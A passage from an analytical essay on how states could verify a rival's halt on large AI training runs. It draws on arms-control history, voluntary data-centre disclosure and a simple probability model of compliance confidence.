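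Remote monitoring failed badly with biological weapons, which can be made in a laboratory that looks like a vaccine laboratory from above. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected in 1989.

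An AI data centre can be as conspicuous as a missile silo, but its purpose is as hard to tell from outside as a laboratory's. The Soviet case also suggests that officials shouldn't expect too much from whistleblowers, since so many people kept the secret for more than a decade.

A numerical limit on nuclear tests led to a dispute over measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought it had misjudged how Soviet rock carried the waves. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after both sides had accepted on-site measurements. A state that estimated a rival's training compute from a data centre's cooling equipment could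 easily start a similar dispute.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting only what they could detect. For example, they left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban because these were difficult to detect from a distance. A certifying state could likewise start with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and lower it as its surveillance improved. In the meantime, it would have to accept that dangerous systems might be possible below the limit.

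### Voluntary disclosure

A rival that refused inspectors might still agree to publish some information or share it privately. Scher and colleagues propose that, before their full treaty takes effect, the United States and China tell each other once a year where their data centres are, how large they are and what their most important AI systems can do. Each would also give notice before a major training run, but neither would have to reveal the models themselves.

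A list of data centres is more useful than a general promise to comply, because outsiders can check parts of it. Satellites are much better at examining a known site than at finding an unknown one. If officials later find an AI data centre missing from the list, they don't have to wonder whether it is an ordinary commercial site they had overlooked, and the rival has to explain why it left the site out.

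If disclosure raised the share of violations that officials caught from 20 to 40 percent, a year in which they caught none would bring their confidence to 86 percent instead of 83, on the same illustrative inputs. The gain is modest because a government with a secret site would leave it off the list. Disclosure combined with a few visits might achieve more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that satellite images are especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A rival that rejects permanent inspectors might accept one visit to a suspect building, particularly if the certifying state offered the same in return.

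### When one breach is too many

The State Department can withdraw a mistaken shrimp certificate, but a secret training run might produce a system that nobody could contain or undo. Scher and colleagues note that the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is generally considered a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. They think a single such failure would defeat a halt on superintelligence.

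This objection raises the level of confidence that a certifying state should demand. In a simple model, the state should continue its halt only if:

chance of compliance > cost of being fooled ÷ (cost of being fooled + cost of wrongly ending the halt)

If being fooled is nine times as bad as wrongly ending the halt, officials need to be 90 percent confident that the rival is complying. One silent year with strong surveillance is barely enough for that. If being fooled is 99 times as bad, they need 99 percent confidence. Even if every year were an independent test, reaching 99 percent would take four silent years with strong surveillance and nineteen with weak. Over nineteen years, a rival that complied throughout would have a 62 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

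On these numbers, outside evidence could rarely justify a first finding that a hostile rival had halted, at least under a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. But the calculation leaves out how long a breach would take. A hidden site with 3,200 H100s would need about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If officials had an independent 20 percent chance of noticing the site in each 90-day period, they would have an 89 percent chance of noticing it before the run finished. Better algorithms would shorten that time, which is another reason to halt research too.

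The model also depends on how much harm wrongly ending the halt would do. That harm could be just as irreversible for anyone who fears an accident in the certifying state's own laboratories as much as one in the rival's. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

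A state that can't certify its rival's halt could keep its own halt in place and demand an explanation, restrict the rival's supply of chips, impose sanctions or ask for a single visit. The longer it waited for an answer before restarting its own development, the more it could lose if the rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.
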